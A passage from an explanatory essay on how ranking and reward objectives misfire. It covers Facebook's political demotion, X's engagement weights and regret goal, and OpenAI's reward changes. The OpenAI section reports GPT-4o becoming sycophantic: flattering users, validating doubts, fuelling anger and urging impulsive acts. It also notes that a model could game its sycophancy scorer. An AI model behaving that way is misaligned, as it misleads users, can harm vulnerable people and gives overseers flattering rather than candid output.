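| High quality | 1,333 | 1,032 | 260 | −23% | −80% |

In 2022, low-quality outlets lost far more than the others. By 2024, high-quality outlets had lost a slightly larger share of their reactions. The researchers' main estimates are a better guide to the typical outlet than the raw averages, because they come from a statistical model that keeps a few prolific outlets from dominating. The table still shows that high-quality outlets lost reactions too.

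However, the choice of years does not resolve the conflict with Facebook's findings, because Facebook ran its internal tests in the same period when the study shows low-quality outlets losing the most. A more likely explanation is that the two sources measured different changes. The internal finding concerns the topic demotion, which Facebook never launched widely. The study covers posts to all users, so it mostly reflects the removal of the weights and the adjustments that followed. Low-quality outlets had been getting about three times as many reactions per post as high-quality ones, so ending the reward for engagement probably hurt them most. A topic demotion, by contrast, would also hurt a sober publisher that covered politics every day.

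The definitions of quality differ too. Talaga and colleagues combined ratings from several expert organisations and divided the 40 outlets into three groups of nearly equal size. This put Fox News in the low group and CNN in the medium one, although Facebook counted both as high-quality. Fox News averaged 8,039 reactions per post, more than any other outlet in the study. If Fox News lost most of its audience, Facebook would have recorded a loss for high-quality news, while the researchers would have recorded a loss for low-quality news. Facebook's comparison group consisted of outlets that users distrusted, and may have included many small sites that were not among the 40.

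In Facebook's tests of ranking without comments and shares, angry reactions to civic posts fell by nearly half, but views fell by only a third. A study of reactions could therefore overstate how much of its audience an outlet lost if it had relied on making people angry. Facebook's view counts are better evidence of what people saw, but outsiders cannot check which publishers Facebook included.

*Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) measured views directly for 130,448 widely shared links from 2017 to 2022. It compared links with similar numbers of shares and clicks from sites with different scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites from 0 to 100 on professional standards. Each extra NewsGuard point was associated with about 31,500 more views in the second quarter of 2020 and about 76,900 more a year later. At that later rate, a link from a site rated 90 would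 get about 2.3 million more views than a similar link from a site rated 60.

Their quarterly estimates end in September 2021, just before the decision to mute sensitive topics, so we cannot tell from them which outlets it hurt most. They do show that well-rated sources had an unusually large advantage in views shortly before the decision. Demoting all political news would have put much of that advantage at risk.

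### After the reversal

When Facebook first announced the tests, Axios' *Facebook tries to end its love-hate affair with politics* (2021) suggested that the company could let each person choose how much political content to see. Facebook began introducing such a setting in September 2024, and at first people had to change the default if they wanted more politics. On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would stop reducing political content, and by May Facebook was describing the setting as a way to see less political content.

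Talaga and colleagues estimate that reactions to news recovered quickly, rising 88% from an average of 633 per post to 1,193. This counts against the idea that Americans had just lost interest in news on Facebook. But their model dates the break to December 9, 2024, a month before the announcement, with a range that extends to January 12. The data end in mid-February, only five weeks after the reversal, and those weeks included Donald Trump's inauguration. The researchers acknowledge that events may explain some of the rise.

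They also write that the increase was confined to low- and medium-quality outlets, but that conclusion depends on their model. In the raw averages, reactions to high-quality outlets also more than doubled between 2024 and early 2025, from 260 to 561, though they remained far below the 2,257 for low-quality outlets.

Evidence from 2026 concerns abuse in the comments. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. It compared the six months before the January 2025 changes with the six months after. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) gives the number of comments that appeared to break Meta's rules:

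| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

The Center classified the comments using language models, which were about 79% accurate when people checked the results, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Errors at that rate make the totals uncertain, but they could not easily produce a fourfold increase if the same models judged both periods. The presidential election fell in the earlier period, so a heated election does not obviously explain the increase either.

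The ranking is only one possible cause. In the same package of changes, Meta loosened its speech rules and removed what Zuckerberg called restrictions on topics like immigration and gender (Fortune, 2025). It also scaled back proactive enforcement in the three areas the Center measured (ASIS International, 2026), so more abusive comments would have stayed up regardless of ranking. Restoring political content would also add to the numbers by showing politicians' posts to more people who might comment on them.

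Meta replied that its regular public reports showed no increase in the prevalence of hateful conduct. This is compatible with the Center's findings, because abuse of politicians could grow substantially without noticeably changing a sitewide figure. Meta had also narrowed its definition of hateful conduct in January 2025, whereas the Center applied the current rules to both periods.

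## Twitter and X: engagement, stated preferences and "unregretted" time

YouTube added satisfaction surveys to watch time, and Facebook stopped crediting political posts for predicted comments and shares. A more radical repair would be to rank posts by stated preference, meaning what users say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues simulated this on Twitter in February 2023, a few months before it became X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus, 2025).

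### What Twitter's ranking amplified

The study's 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility to the author's opponents and how it made them feel about each side.

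The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results, so they could not pick out the most striking ones afterwards. The table shows how many standard deviations the tweets selected by the algorithm differed from the chronological ones. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Algorithm compared with chronological |
|---|---|
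| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

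Anger and hostility were already common among political tweets in the chronological feed, and the algorithm moderately increased both. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

The algorithm left readers feeling more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because platforms choose rankings that keep people coming back. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Yet survey participants only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it.

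Because each person rated both sets of tweets, differences between people cannot explain the results. GPT-4 labelled the tweets separately, and its labels showed a similar pattern. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and answering questions about twenty tweets is quite different from scrolling through them.

The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and those accounts may have learned to write what the algorithm rewards. If so, the algorithm had already influenced both feeds, and the study underestimates its total effect.

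### Ranking by what users say they want

The researchers then built a third feed for each participant out of the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, and it made readers happier. However, almost all of the fall in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

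An invented example shows how this happens. The reader is a Democrat, and the feed has room for two tweets.

| Tweet | Engagement score | Does the reader want more like it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican insults Democrats | 9 | No |
| A Democrat insults Republicans | 8 | Yes |
| A friend's new dog | 4 | Yes |
| Roadworks near the reader's home | 3 | Yes |
| A Republican explains her view on housing | 2 | Indifferent |

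Ranking by engagement fills the feed with the two insults. Ranking by stated preference removes the insult to Democrats and picks two of the three tweets marked "yes", so the insult to Republicans still appears two-thirds of the time. Neither ranking shows the reader the Republican's view on housing. The new feed is much more pleasant, but all the remaining hostility is aimed at Republicans.

The reader's answers in this example are honest, and they are a better guide to what she wants than her replies. But she has no particular reason to object to an insult aimed at someone else. If such insults do harm, the harm falls mainly on the people insulted or on relations between the two sides, and a survey about her own wishes would not measure it. YouTube had the same problem with viewers who were very satisfied with flat-earth videos.

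It is less clear that the preference-based feed would create a serious echo chamber. In the engagement algorithm's feed, 16% of political tweets came from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological feed, though much of what the algorithm chose was angry. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the preference-based feed and the engagement algorithm's feed in how readers felt about either side. The preference-based feed also drew on a tiny pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if a platform searched all its tweets for them.

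People's stated preferences may also depend on whether researchers ask about single tweets or the whole feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants thought about their feeds as a whole and weighed the diversity and balance of perspectives. Someone could want a balanced feed and still answer "no" to most individual tweets from the other side. Adding up those answers would produce a feed the person would not have chosen.

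The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. In the invented example, the reader would see the tweets about the dog and the roadworks, both of which she had asked for. On the real data, this change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It worked because a three-point scale produces many ties, so they could use a second goal to choose among tweets that the user values equally. A platform that ranked by a finely graded prediction would have few exact ties, so it would have to decide how much user satisfaction to give up for less hostility.

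Nobody used these alternative feeds, so the study shows which existing tweets each ranking would select, but not how long people would stay or what authors would start to write if the ranking depended on surveys.

### Unregretted user-seconds

In January 2025, Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in 2022, wrote that X's goal was to "maximize unregretted user-seconds". He added that too much negativity was being pushed, which "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time". He promised to change the algorithm to promote more informative and entertaining posts. Social Media Today (2025), which quoted the post, noted that X had not yet changed anything.

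Musk's diagnosis fits the audit fairly well. Twitter's algorithm had increased the time people spent there while choosing political tweets that were angrier and that they wanted less. Wanting a tweet less is not quite the same as regretting the time spent on it, but it is probably the closest measurement available.

X has not explained how it would calculate the new quantity. A natural definition is

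unregretted seconds = sum over all posts of (seconds spent × probability that the user does not regret them)

Unregretted time is very similar to YouTube's valued watch time, and X could also use surveys to estimate the probability of regret. It would have to decide when to ask, since someone in the middle of an argument may feel the time is well spent and think differently the next morning. It would also have to decide what to ask about, because a person can regret a whole evening on X without regretting any single post, and a score for individual posts would miss this.

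Researchers have tried other ways to identify considered preferences. Milli and colleagues mention one method that infers them from when people return to a platform, and another that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, randomly assigned people to the usual feed or one of five altered ones and surveyed them several times, including about their experience of the platform. X could run the same kind of test and ask about regret, which would help link people's answers to the ranking.

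Even if X could measure regret perfectly, a ranking change that increased unregretted time could also increase regretted time. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes a day on X and regrets 10% of it, which leaves 27 unregretted minutes. After a change to the ranking, they spend 50 minutes and regret 40%, which leaves 30. The objective has improved, although regretted time has risen from 3 minutes to 20. The objective ignores regretted time instead of penalising it. If X subtracted the regretted minutes, the score would fall from 24 to 10.

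X does not appear to have ever published a figure for regret. A year before his announcement, Musk published total user-seconds, which averaged 360.7 billion over seven days, according to *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024). He called this measure the "hardest to game", and a source at the company explained that bots inflate counts of active users more easily than they inflate time. This is a reasonable argument for counting seconds, but it doesn't show whether people regretted the time they spent.

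### What the published code rewards

X has published parts of its ranking code, which offer a partial check on Musk's statement. The 2023 version predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, and was published with their weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by the research centre CSMaP, reported that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to was worth 75. It quoted an observer who found the emphasis on replies very similar to Facebook's meaningful social interactions.

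Lists that circulated later give a reply a weight of 13.5 and a report a weight of −369. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* mentions that Twitter had already updated the file once, which probably explains the reply weight. The next table applies four of these weights to two invented posts.

| | Weight | Guide to a new bus timetable | Taunt at the other party |
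|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Chance of a repost | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a reply | 13.5 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a report | −369 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Score | | 0.134 | 0.251 |

People are more than twice as likely to like the guide and three times as likely to repost it, but the taunt ranks higher because 3% of viewers would reply to it. The penalty for reports does matter, since the taunt would rank below the guide if its chance of being reported rose from 5 in 10,000 to a little over 8. But most people who waste ten minutes on a taunt never report it, so the penalty works much better against abuse than against posts people regret spending time on.

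The public code would not have shown whether X adopted a new objective in early 2025. Social Media Today reports that X failed to keep the 2023 code up to date, despite Musk's pledge. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released new code in January 2026, after Musk promised to republish it every four weeks. The notes to the May 2026 release list only one dated update.

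The new system uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok. X writes in the notes that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and that the model learns what is relevant from each user's engagement history. X changed its prediction method much more than the actions it predicts. The fifteen predicted actions still include likes, replies, reposts, clicks, video views and dwell (lingering on a post). The system does not predict survey answers or estimate regret. Its closest predictions are of negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested".

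The notes do not give the 2026 weights. A detailed list spread among users that January, but *Twitter thoughts for you* (2026) points out that many of its values were the same as in 2023 and seemed to describe the old system. The lack of current weights limits any conclusion, because X could have moved towards Musk's goal by cutting the weight on replies and raising the penalty for "not interested" without changing the published formula. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also expresses doubt that releasing part of the code brings much clarity, since Grok's role in choosing posts is unclear.

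X's statements about its results do not suggest a change of goal either. When it released the code in January 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, cited an increase in the time new users were spending on X. Musk replied to critics, "Yes, the algorithm sucks", and said the company was trying to make it less dumb.

The objective has been announced, but there is no public evidence that X built a measure of regret, ranked posts by it or used it to judge a launch. Without that evidence, this case cannot count as a repair that worked or as one that backfired.

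### Politics in X's feed

Later studies of X provide stronger evidence about how its ranking affects people, though they describe the feed before Musk's announcement. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, reports a field experiment with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

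Turning the algorithm on moved users' political opinions to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

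The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and by political activists, and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. By the same logic, someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows many of the accounts it led them to.

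If a ranking has already changed whom people follow, replacing it will not undo the change. A test that only removes the old ranking, like the 2020 experiments on Facebook's feed, may therefore find no effect even if the ranking did harm. Gauthier and colleagues caution, however, that people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record. They adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, but not for traits such as a desire for control.

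The experiment also qualifies the audit by Milli and colleagues. Neither switch significantly changed how warmly people felt towards the two parties. The irritation readers reported after individual tweets may therefore fade, or be too small to show up in a general measure after seven weeks. Neither switch affected people's satisfaction with life either, although the algorithm increased their engagement with X.

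### Replies and users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users. The researchers collected these in September and October 2024, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism. The researchers then scored the values expressed in posts from the feed of followed accounts and the feed chosen by the algorithm.

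Posts from followed accounts reflected people's values. But the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that ran against those values, as Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) also reports. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, while their replies often went to posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes.

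*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when people chose the values they wanted in their feeds, the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. The newer study by Epstein and colleagues found a negative relationship. The earlier study reordered posts that were already in the feed, while the newer one looked at which posts the algorithm favoured in the first place.

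Epstein and colleagues describe a loop in which angry replies bring more posts of the same kind, which draw more angry replies. The large weight on replies in the 2023 code makes this plausible, but the study only observed people's feeds and did not change how X treated their replies. The mismatch was greater for Democrats, possibly because the algorithm favoured conservative posts in general, which would conflict with many Democrats' values even if they never replied to anything. Gauthier and colleagues found that in 2023 the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%. Epstein told 404 Media that the cause might be the amount of right-wing content on X or a greater tendency among Democrats to argue with it.

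A feed that matched people's values perfectly could create "value echo chambers," a prospect Epstein called scary. Ranking by stated preference raised the same worry.

### The 2026 boost for friends

X has since acknowledged the problem with replies. In July 2026, Bier announced a "small tweak" to make posts more visible to mutuals, people who follow each other. He said the algorithm had lacked this information, which made the replies feel like a "battleground" full of strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

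In August, after leaving the job, Bier responded to the study by Epstein and colleagues. He wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry). X had therefore multiplied that prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which he claimed cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

After this change, a friend's post with a 1% chance of a reply gets as much credit from that term as a stranger's post with a 15% chance. This advantage is far larger than the one friends seem to have had in Facebook's 2018 formula. X's boost makes it harder for a stranger to benefit from provoking people, but it also gives a quarrel between two mutuals 15 times as much credit as before.

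Bier did not say how X defined or counted ragebait, or how long the improvement lasted. *Twitter thoughts for you* found that 27% of the feed came from followed accounts in April and 37% after the change. Several people quoted there were delighted to see their friends again. Others complained that they saw almost nothing else, and one missed good posts from strangers. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that X may have reduced one fault by giving up some of the variety that people use the feed for.

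In October 2026, Musk announced two further changes. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, in Tom's Guide, described them as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. The audit, the field experiment and the study of users' values all used data from 2023 or 2024, so they cannot show whether this move or the boost for friends has improved the feed.

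## Two reward changes at OpenAI that changed more than intended

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of data. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning to train it to increase a weighted combination of reward signals. Some signals concern whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

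In April 2025, a change to these signals made ChatGPT flatter its users. By November, another had made it mention goblins unusually often. Most of the changes at YouTube and Facebook began as repairs, but OpenAI intended these two to make ChatGPT more useful and more enjoyable to talk to, and made repairs afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

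One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of responses that agree with them.

Users complained immediately that ChatGPT had become absurdly sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the example of a user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

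In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not explain what that signal measures or give any of the weights.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody touches the primary signal. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. One possible response points out the flaw, and another calls the plan brilliant. The signals score them as follows:

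| Signal | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Pleasant tone | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Predicted thumbs-up | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At first, the primary signal has a weight of 1, tone has a weight of 0.5, and the thumbs-up signal isn't in use. One team then proposes adding the thumbs-up signal with a weight of 0.4, and another proposes doubling the weight on tone.

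| Version | Primary signal's share of total weight | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Thumbs-up added | 53% | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Tone doubled | 50% | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Both changes | 42% | 1.60 | 1.66 |

The primary signal keeps its weight of 1 throughout, but its share of the total falls. Either change alone leaves the candid response ahead, so a test that only checked which response won would approve both. Together, they put the flattering response ahead. The final gap is small, but training repeats the comparison over a great many prompts, so a small and consistent advantage can become a habit. (A signal's share of the weight is only a rough guide to its influence. If a signal gives nearly every response the same score, it changes little whatever its weight.)

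There is good evidence that people reward flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that responses matching a user's stated view often got higher preference ratings. It also describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in Science, in which advice that validated the 2,405 participants made them surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave this advice, so a thumbs-up from them would count in favour of advice that had these harmful effects.

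The immediate complaints are strong evidence that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The evidence on which change caused this is weaker, because OpenAI gave no results for models trained without individual changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the teams investigating the update attributed the sycophancy to putting too much weight on exchanges users had liked. This fits OpenAI's account, since adding weight to one signal reduces the relative influence of the others.

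### How the update passed review

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. This was surprising, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behavior, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

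OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users. According to four employees, a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. But the test had much the same fault as the new reward used in training, since both relied on what users liked. HH could have done well by being more helpful or more flattering.

OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, in what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite their concerns. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

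The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the fault before the launch and gave it less weight than the usage figures.

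### The rollback and the promised reforms

OpenAI monitored the new model over the weekend. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

That earlier version, released in late March and known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback undid the April change but left an older, milder form of the sycophancy, so the thumbs-up signal can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy that spring.

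Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. HH was available for only a few days, but the article describes conversations throughout the spring and summer, so most of these crises probably had little to do with HH. A collection of cases also can't show how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway.

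OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the model was qualitative. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

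Most of these reforms would help OpenAI notice a bad reward after training on it. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, addressed the reward more directly. In it, OpenAI acknowledged relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, much as YouTube had done. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

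### A reward for being nerdy

OpenAI's first statement also promised to let users choose among several default personalities. By November 2025, the choices included "Cynic", "Robot", "Listener" and "Nerd", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). The instructions for the last of these, which OpenAI calls "Nerdy", told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also created a reward signal to encourage this style.

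OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming, since the use of a rare word can nearly triple and the word can still be rare.

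With GPT-5.4, the creatures became even more common, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

These figures implicated the personality but not necessarily the reward, because the playful instructions could have produced the metaphors by themselves. OpenAI therefore looked at outputs from reinforcement learning. It compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task, and checked how the Nerdy reward had scored them. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the outputs with creatures scored higher. (This is a percentage of datasets, so it doesn't tell us how often an individual goblin raised a score, or by how much.)

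Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some topics lead to both goblins and high scores. It doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the reward, since a response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful throughout. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing the word and scoring the response again, but its post gives no such results. Either way, outputs with goblins tended to get higher rewards, so training made them more common.

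#### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but goblins also appeared without it. To investigate, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, a rise from 20 to 60 mentions per thousand responses with the instructions would be proportional to a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 without them. The model had learned a habit that spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it.

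The goblins also got into the training data for later models. Companies often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of those outputs mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more often. Its new outputs can then end up in later examples, which keeps the habit going even without the reward that started it.

OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it identified the cause of the goblin mentions, and its investigators found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data. They also classed mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

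OpenAI made four repairs:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses.
- It removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures.
- It filtered training data containing creature words.
- It added an instruction to suppress the creatures when GPT-5.5 runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where employees had noticed them during testing.

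The instruction in Codex treats only the symptom, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it and bring the goblins back. Removing the reward and filtering the data address the causes, but a word filter can only catch tics that someone has already noticed. The post gives no figures for a model trained after all these repairs, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

The goblins were mostly harmless, and people found them either annoying or charming. The case matters because OpenAI traced how the habit spread from a reward for one optional personality to the model's other responses, and then to the training data for a later model. Its public account of the GPT-4o update has nothing comparable.

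The goblins were also unusually easy to trace because the word can be counted. Wu and colleagues point out that phrase counts measure only surface language, whereas identifying sycophancy requires comparing what a model endorsed with what the situation warranted. If a reward for a friendly personality made a model slightly softer in its criticism, and this spread in the same way, there would be no odd word to search for.

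### Putting sycophancy into the reward

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. Changing the system prompt is easier, but the company considered it less effective.

On a prepared set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, compared with 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

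These are large improvements, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the change. OpenAI does not say whether it scored sycophancy the same way in training and in testing. If it did, the model could have learned to satisfy that scoring method without improving as much by other measures. The figures from real traffic better reflect everyday use, but they still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy.

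Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. However, GPT-5 had trouble recognising harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated that an October update then reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

#### Complaints about coldness

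Some users disliked GPT-5, saying that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by making it "warmer and friendlier", because people had found it too formal. The announcement promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. A developer who quoted it in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in responses where it hadn't before.

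There was some reason to worry about making the model warmer. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes have consequences. They were also more likely to affirm false beliefs, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Standard benchmark scores did not fall, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem.

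OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT more appealing. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year-end. This brought back some of the pressure that had favoured HH, which had also done well on daily use.

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone. It made GPT-5.1 more conversational in November, and users then complained that it was overfamiliar. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* announced an update to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends in ChatGPT's most-used model. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* reports that the previous model could seem overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions.

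The complaints about GPT-5's formality are the clearest sign of overcorrection. Too much warmth could just as easily lead an assistant to make assumptions about people's feelings. OpenAI changed many things between models, so none of these complaints shows that the sycophancy reward caused the change in tone. People who complain also may not be typical users.

### Independent tests in 2026

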